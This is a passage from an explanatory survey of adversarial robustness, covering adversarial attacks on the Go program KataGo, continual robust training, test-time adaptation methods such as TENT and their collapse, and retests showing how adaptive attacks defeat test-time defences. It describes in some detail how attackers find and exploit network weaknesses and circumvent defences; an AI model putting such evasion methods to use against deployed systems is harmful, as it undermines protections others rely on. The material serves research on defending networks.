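### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

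These results all concern a single type of change, with a fixed limit. In the board game Go, by contrast, an attacker can make any legal move. Each game's result also shows whether a strategy worked, so a network can learn from its defeats without a person labelling them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go as an unusually favourable setting for a defence, partly because Go programs already play much better than people.

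Their experiments used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on the Go program KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and the attacker captures it. The attacking program won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, though it is otherwise so weak that it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

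KataGo's developer responded by retraining. From December 2022, a small share of the games that KataGo played against itself for training began from positions typical of the attack. The share started at 0.08% and grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker, so researchers trained new attackers against them:

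| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Further adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. The developer added positions from both December 2023 attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, another version of the ring attack still won more than half its games, even when KataGo searched very heavily.

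Perhaps KataGo had trained on too few of these positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine training rounds of their own, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the new network.

With a moderate amount of search, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on. After nine rounds, it could also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But the ninth-round attacker, which trained against this final network, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. That attacker had used 26% as much total computing power as the network.

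Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate networks. With less than 5% of the final network's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had therefore made the attack harder against a program that searches more.

All of these attackers again captured a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it in ways that made little difference to a human defender. The network had learned to handle particular versions of the trick without learning the general rule that amateurs pick up easily.

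Changing the type of network did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, and an adapted ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suggest that the weakness may come from self-play training, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never need to learn to judge such rings.

### Forgetting earlier lessons

In both the digit and the Go experiments, the networks kept their defences against earlier attacks. Nguyen and colleagues left the old fooling images in the training data, and the Go network's training data included games from all earlier rounds. Training only on the newest failures can cause catastrophic forgetting.

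A network forgets because it uses the same weights for many inputs. Suppose an old picture of a cat and a new picture of a fox share a feature, such as pointed ears. Training on the fox reduces the weight that connects this feature to the cat score, which also lowers the cat score of the old picture. Training uses only the loss on the new picture to update the weights, so nothing counteracts this drop.

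A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that errors on them count toward the loss again. It requires keeping the old data, or a way to generate it, and the extra examples make each update slower. For attacks, a developer can keep the attack method and rerun it against the current weights to generate new examples.

### When new types of attack keep arriving

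Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a developer who learns of new types of attack one after another and has to update a deployed network each time. Their main test on CIFAR-10 introduced four types in this order:

1. changes with a limit on their combined size across all pixels
2. distortions that shift parts of the picture slightly
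3. changes with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel
4. changes to the colours.

A network trained only on the first type of attack classified 70% of pictures correctly under that attack, but only 2% under the distortions. Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on each new type in turn, continuing training from its existing weights. They compared training on the newest attack alone with two forms of replay. One picks a single known attack for each batch, favouring those that currently cause the most errors. The other tries every known attack on each picture and trains on the most damaging one.

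They also tested a regulariser, an additional term in the loss that discourages some property of the network. Theirs penalises how far an attack can move the raw class scores:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the class scores of training picture $x_i$, $C(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions that the attack allows, and $m$ is the number of pictures. Suppose a picture has scores of 5, 2 and 0, and the attack changes them to 4, 3 and 1. The distance between the two sets of scores is $\sqrt{1+1+1}$, or about 1.7. The usual setting in these experiments adds half of that distance to the loss, even though the top class has not changed.

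The next table shows the network's accuracy under the distortions as it learned about later attacks. The last column gives the final share of pictures it classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Fine-tuning method | After training on distortions | After per-pixel changes | After colour changes | Correct under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
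| Newest attack only, with regulariser | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with regulariser | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| Replay, most damaging attack per picture | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

Training on only the newest attack erased almost all of the network's protection against distortions within two updates. A routine accuracy test would have missed this, because the network still classified 90% of normal pictures correctly, more than any version that used replay. The regulariser slowed the forgetting considerably but was not a substitute for replay.

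The regulariser was also not clearly better than the more thorough form of replay. The reported training times, including the initial training, add up to about 27 hours for each of the last two methods in the table. The thorough replay gave slightly better protection against all four attacks together, while the regulariser had slightly higher average accuracy over the four. The regulariser's last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, which matters when attackers are already using a new method.

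Training a new network on all four attacks at once gave 37.4% in the last column but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch also gave better results than continued fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best in general.

### Protection against an attack nobody has seen

The regulariser also improved resistance to attacks that the network had not trained on. In the main test, adding a stronger version of it to the initial training raised accuracy under distortions the network had not yet trained on from 2% to 48%. It also doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on normal pictures by almost two percentage points. In a separate comparison, a weaker setting raised accuracy under distortions from 1% to 17%.

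Dai and colleagues explain the improvement with a bound on the difference between the average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ that two attacks cause:

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_1(x_i) + s_2(x_i)\right) + D$$

For each of $n$ sample pictures, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the farthest the two attacks can move the class scores. $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ accounts for the limited size of the sample. Both attacks start from the same pictures, so if neither can move the scores far, both losses must stay close to the loss on normal pictures.

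To use this bound against a future attack, a developer would need to know how far that attack can move the scores. The regulariser reduces this distance for attacks the developer already has. It may do so for other attacks too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

After training on the first two types of attack with the regulariser and one-attack replay, the network was 63% accurate under the unseen colour changes but only 15% accurate under the unseen per-pixel changes. Dai and colleagues trained networks on one type of attack and then tried twelve types on each picture. Without a regulariser, the networks classified at most 1.3% of pictures correctly under all twelve. With the best regulariser they compared, the figure was 8.4%.

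How much this matters depends on where the next failure comes from. If a new camera makes pictures darker, later pictures from that camera will probably resemble those the updated network has trained on, and nobody is searching for ones it will get wrong. Retraining can also stop an attacker who keeps sending the same input. But an attacker who can study the updated network can search for a new weakness, as happened with the digits and in Go.

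A fair test of an update against such an attacker therefore has to use attacks made against the new weights. Tseng and colleagues' final network would have looked almost secure if they had tested it only on the attackers from earlier rounds.

They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and suggested that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Producing that variety is difficult because, over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They propose developing faster ways to find attacks, or defences that update the network while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

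## Adapting to new conditions from unlabelled inputs

When conditions change, people often can't label new inputs quickly enough to retrain the network. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 classifies 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 18% of those in ImageNet-C, a test collection of pictures with heavy noise, blur and other corruption. Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of the lost accuracy using only the unlabelled pictures, and the simplest method does this without changing any of the learned weights.

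### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $h$ is the feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights that scale and shift the result. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch and keeps running averages of them. A deployed network normally uses these stored averages. The adaptation method replaces them with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the batch the network is about to classify.

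Suppose a network reduces each picture to one number, with cats around −2 and dogs around +2, and classifies anything above 0 as a dog. The numbers within each class have a standard deviation of 0.5, so almost every picture is classified correctly. A new camera then adds 3 to every number. The cats now lie around 1, and the network classifies 98% of them as dogs. In a batch with as many cats as dogs, the new average is 3. Subtracting this average from every number moves both classes back to where they were, which removes the errors the camera caused without using any labels.

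This works only if the batch has a normal mix of classes. If 90% of the pictures are cats, the average with the new camera is 1.4, and subtracting it leaves the cats around −0.4. The network then calls about 21% of them dogs. The same would happen with the old camera, where the network made almost no errors before the update. A batch of one picture has a related problem, because one picture gives a poor estimate of the average.

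### Training on a side task

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) introduced a method that updates the network on a task for which the correct answer is always available. A common choice is to predict how far a picture has been rotated:

1. During training, the network learns to predict both the class of a picture and its rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The two tasks share the early layers and have separate final layers.
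2. In use, a program rotates the new picture by a known angle $r$ and computes the loss $-\log q_r$, where $q_r$ is the probability that the network gives to that angle.
3. The program adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, such methods change only the shared layers.
4. The adjusted network classifies the original picture.

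The program rotates the picture by a known angle, which gives the network a correct label for the rotation, though not for the class. The hope is that features that help the network recognise the rotation of, say, a foggy picture will also help it recognise the class.

The 2019 paper reported substantially better performance under distribution shift and no drop on familiar data. The baseline was a network trained on both tasks but not updated during use, which matters because learning a side task can itself make a network more robust. An online version keeps the network's changes from one image to the next, on the assumption that conditions stay the same or change smoothly.

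Developers have to plan for this method because the network must learn the side task before deployment. *Tent* (2020) points out that too much progress on the side task can also harm classification, so these methods have to limit their updates.

### Minimising entropy

The method in *Tent*, usually written TENT, works on a network that has had no special training. It reduces the entropy of the network's own predictions. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has the same. For a batch of $B$ pictures and $C$ classes, the loss is

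$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for picture $i$. TENT first recomputes the normalisation statistics from the batch. It then takes one training step on this loss, changing only the scale and shift weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers.

The case of two classes shows what a step does. Let $p$ be the probability of the favoured class and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The entropy changes with $z$ at the rate

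$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.7, then $z$ is about 0.85. The entropy changes with $z$ at a rate of −0.85 × 0.21, or about −0.18, so raising $z$ lowers the entropy. One gradient descent step with a step size of 1 raises $z$ to about 1.03 and the confidence from 70% to 74%. After seven such steps, the confidence is above 90%.

This calculation does not use the true class. Ordinary training with a label would have raised $z$ by 0.30 if the favoured class was right and lowered it by 0.70 if it was wrong. The entropy step therefore raises $z$ by less than labelled training would when the favoured class is right, and moves it in the wrong direction when that class is wrong.

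TENT can still correct errors because all inputs share the same weights. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, explain that minimising its loss moves the boundary between classes away from dense groups of inputs and into the gaps between them. This would probably give poor results if the network started from random weights, but a trained network's boundary is already in roughly the right place.

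The cats and dogs example also shows what the entropy loss does without the normalisation update. If the new camera adds 1.5 to every number, the cats lie around −0.5 and the network labels 16% of them as dogs. The rest are still on the correct side, but most are close to the boundary. If the log-odds are twice an input's distance from the boundary, the cats on the correct side push the boundary to the right until it lies halfway between the two groups, where almost no errors remain. But if the camera adds 3, nearly all the cats are on the wrong side. Both groups then push the boundary to the left, and the network ends up labelling every picture as a dog.

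### Seventy-five conditions compared

 Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested these updates on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 conditions had 10,000 pictures, and every method started from the same network. The table gives the average accuracy at three of the levels:

| Severity | Fixed network | Normalisation update only | TENT |
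|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all conditions, TENT gained 13.3 percentage points and the normalisation update alone gained 12.2, so most of TENT's benefit came from a step that involves no learning. TENT gained 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 5 on weather effects such as snow and fog, where the fixed network had lost less accuracy. Under the heaviest impulse noise, accuracy was 27% with the fixed network, 64% with the normalisation update alone, and 67% with TENT.

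Each method also made the network worse in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, under which the fixed network was still at least 90% accurate. With the mildest change in brightness, TENT lost 1.1 points and the normalisation update lost 0.8. These losses are small, and averaging over the whole benchmark hides them, but a deployed network may operate in such conditions most of the time.

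EATA, a 2022 extension of TENT that skips some inputs, did almost nothing. Its accuracy differed from the normalisation update's by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filters, and one of their settings probably explains it. EATA skips a picture if its class probabilities are too similar to the average for the pictures it has already learned from, and Guha Majumdar and Saha set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, even a fully confident answer has a similarity of about 0.32 to that average, so the filter would reject nearly everything. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the similarity would be about 0.03 and the picture would pass. The result is therefore probably due more to this setting than to EATA in general.

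Settings are a wider problem for these methods. Sreeram and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues' *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) had already criticised the methods for being sensitive to their settings and to the choice of original network. A deployed system without labels can't search for good settings the way a developer with labelled test data can.

### How a network collapses

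If a network labels every picture a dog with complete certainty, its predictions have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Its loss is therefore the same as that of a network that is always certain and correct. Training may push a network towards this kind of failure if it makes a few wrong answers more confident, because the resulting changes to the shared weights can pull other inputs towards the same classes. Training on those inputs then reinforces the change.

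Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, tested how often this happens when pictures arrive singly and the network updates after each one. They used 50,000 ImageNet pictures for each of 15 types of corruption, and a ResNet-50 whose normalisation layers do not depend on the batch. They ran one test in which they restored the original weights before each new type of corruption, and another in which the network went through all 15 without a reset. They also repeated the fog test 100 times with different random seeds and counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%.

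| Method | Accuracy with a reset before each corruption | Accuracy without these resets | Fog runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 1.3% | 100% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 0% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 33% |
| OriTTA (their method) | 49.6% | 40.8% | 0% |

Without resets, TENT's accuracy was 12% on the first type of corruption and below 1% on the second. ReCAP, a more recent method, did well on the first three types, but its accuracy then fell below 10%. A single run can also be misleading, since a developer who tested ReCAP once on fog would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no collapse.

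Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six severe corruptions. TENT did better when two of the corruptions returned, with accuracy under Gaussian noise rising from 74.4% to 76.4%. But their network made only 256 updates, each averaged over a batch, while the network in the other study made 50,000 updates per corruption, each from a single image. The result is reassuring for short streams with reasonably sized batches, but it is little evidence of how TENT would perform over months of use.

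### Skipping inputs, anchoring weights and resetting

One precaution is to learn only from predictions that are likely to be right. EATA skips pictures whose entropy is above $0.4\ln C$, which is 0.92 for ten classes. If the network gives one class 70% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 1.27 and EATA skips the picture. If it gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the entropy is only 0.61 and EATA may learn from it. The filter therefore removes predictions spread over many classes but lets through those split between two, as well as confident mistakes. SAR uses a similar filter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes how SAR also looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely alter the entropy.

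Methods that adapt by lowering entropy also need to filter out pictures of unknown classes, because lowering the entropy of these pictures pushes them into the wrong class. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, show that the entropies of known and unknown classes overlap, so they filter by similarity instead. Their method compares each picture's features with the network's weights for each class, finds the threshold that best divides the batch into a similar and a dissimilar group, and learns only from the similar group. Like other detectors based on features, it can miss new classes that resemble known ones.

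Anchoring limits how far the weights can move from their original values. EATA adds a penalty to the loss, which has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{0}$ is the original value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates how much the network's predictions on familiar data depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Important weights therefore cost more to change. Corrales and Ríos Insua interpret such penalties as a prior belief that the original weights are roughly right, which the new inputs can gradually outweigh. Another method, CoTTA, restores a random selection of weights to their original values at each step. The difficulty in both cases is choosing the strength, because an anchor that prevents collapse can also prevent useful adaptation.

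A reset restores all the adapted weights at once. RDumb (Press and colleagues, 2023) does this at fixed intervals. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RDumb showed periodic resets can outperform much more sophisticated methods. This means that starting over often worked better than keeping what those methods had learned over a long stream. But a fixed schedule can discard a good adaptation, or leave a collapsed network running until the next reset.

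Newer methods try to reset the network only when necessary. OriTTA stores one picture for each class and regularly reclassifies them. A working network should spread its answers over the classes, so OriTTA restores the original weights if more than a quarter of the pictures get the same answer. This check does not depend on which classes are currently arriving, but the network itself labelled the stored pictures, and some of those labels may be wrong.

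Doloriel and colleagues instead cover small parts of each picture and measure how much the entropy changes. They expect large changes from a network that is becoming overconfident, and reset it when the running average of these changes exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. They also skip the roughly 20% of pictures with the smallest changes, because the network has little to learn from them. On ImageNet-C with one picture at a time, their method had an average error of 37.1%, the lowest in their comparison. They describe the link between this signal and collapse as an observed correlation, and they tested it only on artificial corruptions.

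### How fast a network can recover

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, asked how many batches a network needs to recover after a shift. They define recovery as the point after which the chance of exceeding a target error stays below a chosen limit. The target is set relative to the best result that training on the unlabelled loss could reach near the original weights, so a network can meet this definition and still make many mistakes.

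Their main condition is that the unlabelled loss must point in roughly the same direction as the true one:

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle \;\ge\; \alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta$$

Here $\nabla\psi$ is the gradient of the unlabelled loss, such as entropy, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient that true labels would give. $\alpha$ measures how well the two gradients agree, and $\zeta$ allows for some systematic disagreement. In the two-class example with 70% confidence, the product of the gradients divided by the squared true gradient is +0.59 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. The condition applies to gradients averaged over the inputs, so it can still hold when some answers are wrong, if the right ones outweigh them.

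When the systematic disagreement is small enough, the recovery time grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. $B$ is the batch size, $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess error, and $K$ is 1 for independent inputs and larger for related ones. Zhou and colleagues proved that no method limited to such unlabelled gradients can do fundamentally better, and that simple gradient steps come close to this limit. In a simulation, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the recovery time from 77 batches to 19. If the systematic disagreement is too large for the target error, their guarantee fails however long the network adapts.

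Related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, make a batch less informative. If the dependence between batches falls to a quarter of its previous value with each step in time, $K$ is 5 in the formula, so a batch of 200 pictures is only as informative as 40 independent ones.

Frequent shifts add up as well. The share of time that a network spends above its target error is at most

$$\delta + \frac{(S+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

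where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure after recovery, $S$ the number of shifts, $\tau$ the recovery time and $T$ the total number of batches. With a 5% chance of failure, nine shifts and a recovery time of 100 batches, the bound for a stream of 10,000 batches is 15%. With 99 shifts it is over 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The proofs assume that the unlabelled loss is bowl-shaped near the original weights and that the weights stay in that region. Deep networks need not satisfy this, so the measurements of alignment on real networks are more informative. Zhou and colleagues ran TENT on ImageNet-C and made consecutive pictures increasingly related:

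| Relation between consecutive pictures | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy | Corruptions on which TENT helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 of 15 |

The corruptions were the same in every row, so the order of the pictures alone turned a large gain into a large loss. But measuring the alignment requires true labels, so a deployed system can't use it as a warning.

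### Adapting to a deadline

In most tests, the next batch is sent only after the network finishes updating on the current one. Sreeram and colleagues instead compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under time limits. In the strictest test, a batch of 64 pictures arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the fixed network could process them, and the system lost any batch it was too busy to accept. The last column counts the pictures in lost batches as wrong.

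| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches processed | Accuracy over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Normalisation update only | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97% | 30.8% |
| TENT | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41% | 16.6% |
| ETA (EATA without its anchor) | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 41% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method without a time limit, but under this one it did worse than the unadapted network. Across 240 tests with different time limits and corruptions, CMF came first in 29 and ETA in 103. With four times as long between batches, the ranking was almost the same as without a limit. Nearly all of the time that adaptation adds is spent updating the weights after the network has answered, so a system with quiet periods could perhaps adapt then.

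Stopping adaptation early can leave a network less accurate than if it had never adapted. In another test, each method had one extra second to adapt, enough for about 20 batches or fewer in most cases, and then had to freeze the network. Five of the six methods that train weights fell to 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. These five also replaced the stored normalisation statistics, and had seen too few batches to estimate new ones well. The sixth, SHOT-IM, kept the original statistics and stayed at 32%.

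### Errors that no unlabelled input reveals

Blur, noise and a changed sensor are good candidates for unlabelled adaptation because they affect many inputs in a similar way. If the classes remain distinct and the network still gets enough answers right, the inputs together contain evidence of how to undo the change. The fog results show that the success of adaptation depends on the method and the input stream as well as the type of shift.

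A confident mistake provides no such evidence. Suppose a network classifies every chinchilla as a hamster with 99% confidence. The chinchillas form a group far from any decision boundary, and the entropy of the predictions is already close to zero. A TENT step would slightly increase that confidence. The same applies to the altered panda that a network confidently classified as a gibbon. Recomputing the normalisation statistics wouldn't help much either, because one altered picture barely changes the average of a batch.

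Entropy also can't be used to detect that cats and dogs have swapped names, because a prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog has the same entropy as one of 10% cat and 90% dog. More unlabelled pictures would not expose the error, but even a few labels would, such as those that WISE-ATTA requests during adaptation.

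## Defences that change while they are under attack

If developers retrain a network only every few months, an attacker who finds a weakness can have months to exploit it. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argued that making fixed networks more accurate would not solve this problem, and proposed models that change continually during use. The article contains arguments and simple calculations but no experiments.

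### One mistake, sent repeatedly

The attack he described requires no knowledge of the network and no altered pictures. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the network gets one wrong, then keeps sending that input. If the network's usual error rate is $r$, finding a mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. Out of $m$ inputs, the share that the network gets wrong is then about

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

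An attacker needs about 50 tries to find an input that a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate gets wrong. If they then repeat that input until they have sent 10,000, the classifier will get about 99.5% of them wrong. To keep that figure to 5%, its usual error rate would have to be about 0.01%. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more errors than that.

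Adversarial training does not help here, because it generally doesn't lower the error rate on ordinary inputs and often raises it. Abstention makes mistakes harder to find, but the attacker still needs only one. Choosing answers at random according to the network's probabilities helps a little, but the attacker can look for an input whose correct class is not the most probable one, which the network will get wrong at least half the time.

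A system that remembers its inputs can do better. Goodfellow's example stores every input and abstains if the same one arrives again, so an attacker can exploit each mistake only once. He offered it as a demonstration, not a practical defence. If two people received the same email and both asked whether it was spam, the system would refuse to answer the second. An attacker could also get around it by adding a little noise to the input each time, or by using their own copy of the network to find 10,000 different inputs it gets wrong and sending each one once.

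To stop an attacker who has a copy, the network would have to change unpredictably, so that the copy soon went out of date. Goodfellow acknowledged that developers have a good reason to freeze their networks, because training updates can often ruin a model, whereas a fixed model can be tested thoroughly before release. He also doubted that change alone would be enough, and suggested combining it with abstention, requests for correct labels when activity looks suspicious, and limits on how many queries each user can make, which would give the network time to change before an attacker found the next weakness.

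The danger also depends on how easily and safely an attacker can experiment. Someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, and only one has to pass. Trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance is riskier, because a person who keeps returning in strange glasses may be arrested.

### Cleaning the input or adjusting the network

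Test-time defences change the model or the input during use to resist attack. Most that researchers have tested address a narrower problem than Goodfellow's. They try to classify each slightly altered picture correctly, whether or not the attacker sends it again.

Some of these defences clean the input. AID-purifier uses a supervised detector to guide the cleaning rather than to raise an alarm. It changes the picture in ten small steps so that the detector is less likely to classify it as an attack, then passes the result to the classifier.

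Others adjust the classifier itself. Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, describe a method that retrains a network briefly before every answer:

1. Before deployment, developers attack their own network and store the attacked pictures with the originals and the correct labels. For CIFAR-10, they stored four attacked pictures for every original.
2. When a new picture arrives, the system finds the stored pictures with the most similar features (1,024 of them for CIFAR-10).
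3. It trains on most of these pictures, stops when its performance on the rest no longer improves, and classifies the new picture.
4. It then trains briefly on the original training data to correct any side effects, and keeps the resulting weights for the next input.

The method needs the stored attacks because training on normal pictures alone could reinforce a mistake. If an attacker alters a picture of a car so that its features resemble a truck's, the most similar normal pictures will mostly show trucks, and training on them would make the network more likely to answer "truck". The stored attacks with similar features come from many classes, so training on them teaches the network to rely less on the misleading patterns.

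Under a standard PGD attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 6.7% of pictures correctly without this defence and 87.5% with it. But the attack targeted the original weights, which the defence changed before the network classified each picture. When Wu, Yuan and Wu tested an attacker who knew the weights after every earlier update, accuracy fell to 14.9%. They considered such an attacker unrealistic because, on a public service, other people's inputs would keep changing the network. The defence was also slow, taking about a second for a CIFAR-10 picture and 20 to 40 seconds for an ImageNet picture.

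*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could succeed without seeing the network's current weights. The attacker runs a copy of the defence and sees how it changes the network in response to a set of altered pictures. The attacker then adjusts the pictures to fool all the versions of the network the copy has produced so far, and repeats the process. The resulting pictures often fool the real defence too, even though its random choices differ from the copy's.

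This attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy was 39.6% with the defence and 44.3% without it, so the defence made the network easier to attack. Wu, Yuan and Wu also proposed an extension of the defence that keeps updating its stored attacks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the retest, reports 23.5% accuracy for this extension when the attacker could follow its updates. The attacker controlled every input in all of these tests, so they did not measure how much other people's inputs would interfere with the attack.

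Chen and colleagues also tested DENT, which tries to resist attacks by minimising entropy. Its developers reported that it raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack by more than 20 percentage points. Across seven such networks, Chen and colleagues found effects ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. They designed their attacks to produce wrong answers with high confidence, and lowering entropy tends to reinforce confident answers. When the attacker could also choose the order of the pictures, DENT failed completely.

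A variant of Rejectron, the algorithm that rejects part of a batch, gave similar results. When applied to a deep network that classified traffic signs, it worked against pictures made with one standard attack. But the system accepted and misclassified almost unchanged pictures made with another attack. It also rejected every picture that was merely a little brighter than usual. These results do not contradict the theorem about Rejectron, because the theorem is useful only when the collection of possible rules is limited.

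### Nine defences retested

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of these retests. It covers nine defences, of which seven change the input and two change the network's internal calculations. The attacker knew everything about each defence except the random numbers it would use.

These defences run a series of optimisation steps before the network answers, which makes it hard to compute the gradient that attacks use to choose how to change each pixel. Croce and colleagues therefore adapted the attack to each defence. Sometimes they computed the gradient as if the cleaning steps left the picture unchanged. For the defence that needed the most steps, they averaged the gradients over the partly cleaned pictures. When a defence made random choices, they averaged over repeated runs.

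Croce and colleagues also attacked the undefended network and tried the resulting pictures on the defended one. Some of the original papers had done this with AutoAttack and obtained misleading results. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network, and it often fails against robust networks, so most of the "attacked" pictures in these tests were unaltered. For a defence called SODEF, such a test gave an accuracy of 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead used the most damaging altered version of every picture, even if it had not fooled the undefended network, and measured 52.2%.

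The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the same network's accuracy under attack without the defence, and the last gives the time the defended network takes to answer, relative to the undefended one.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy | Without the defence | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
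| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or up to 2/255 against closed-loop control. The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from repeating its original test, in which its developers had reported about 50%.

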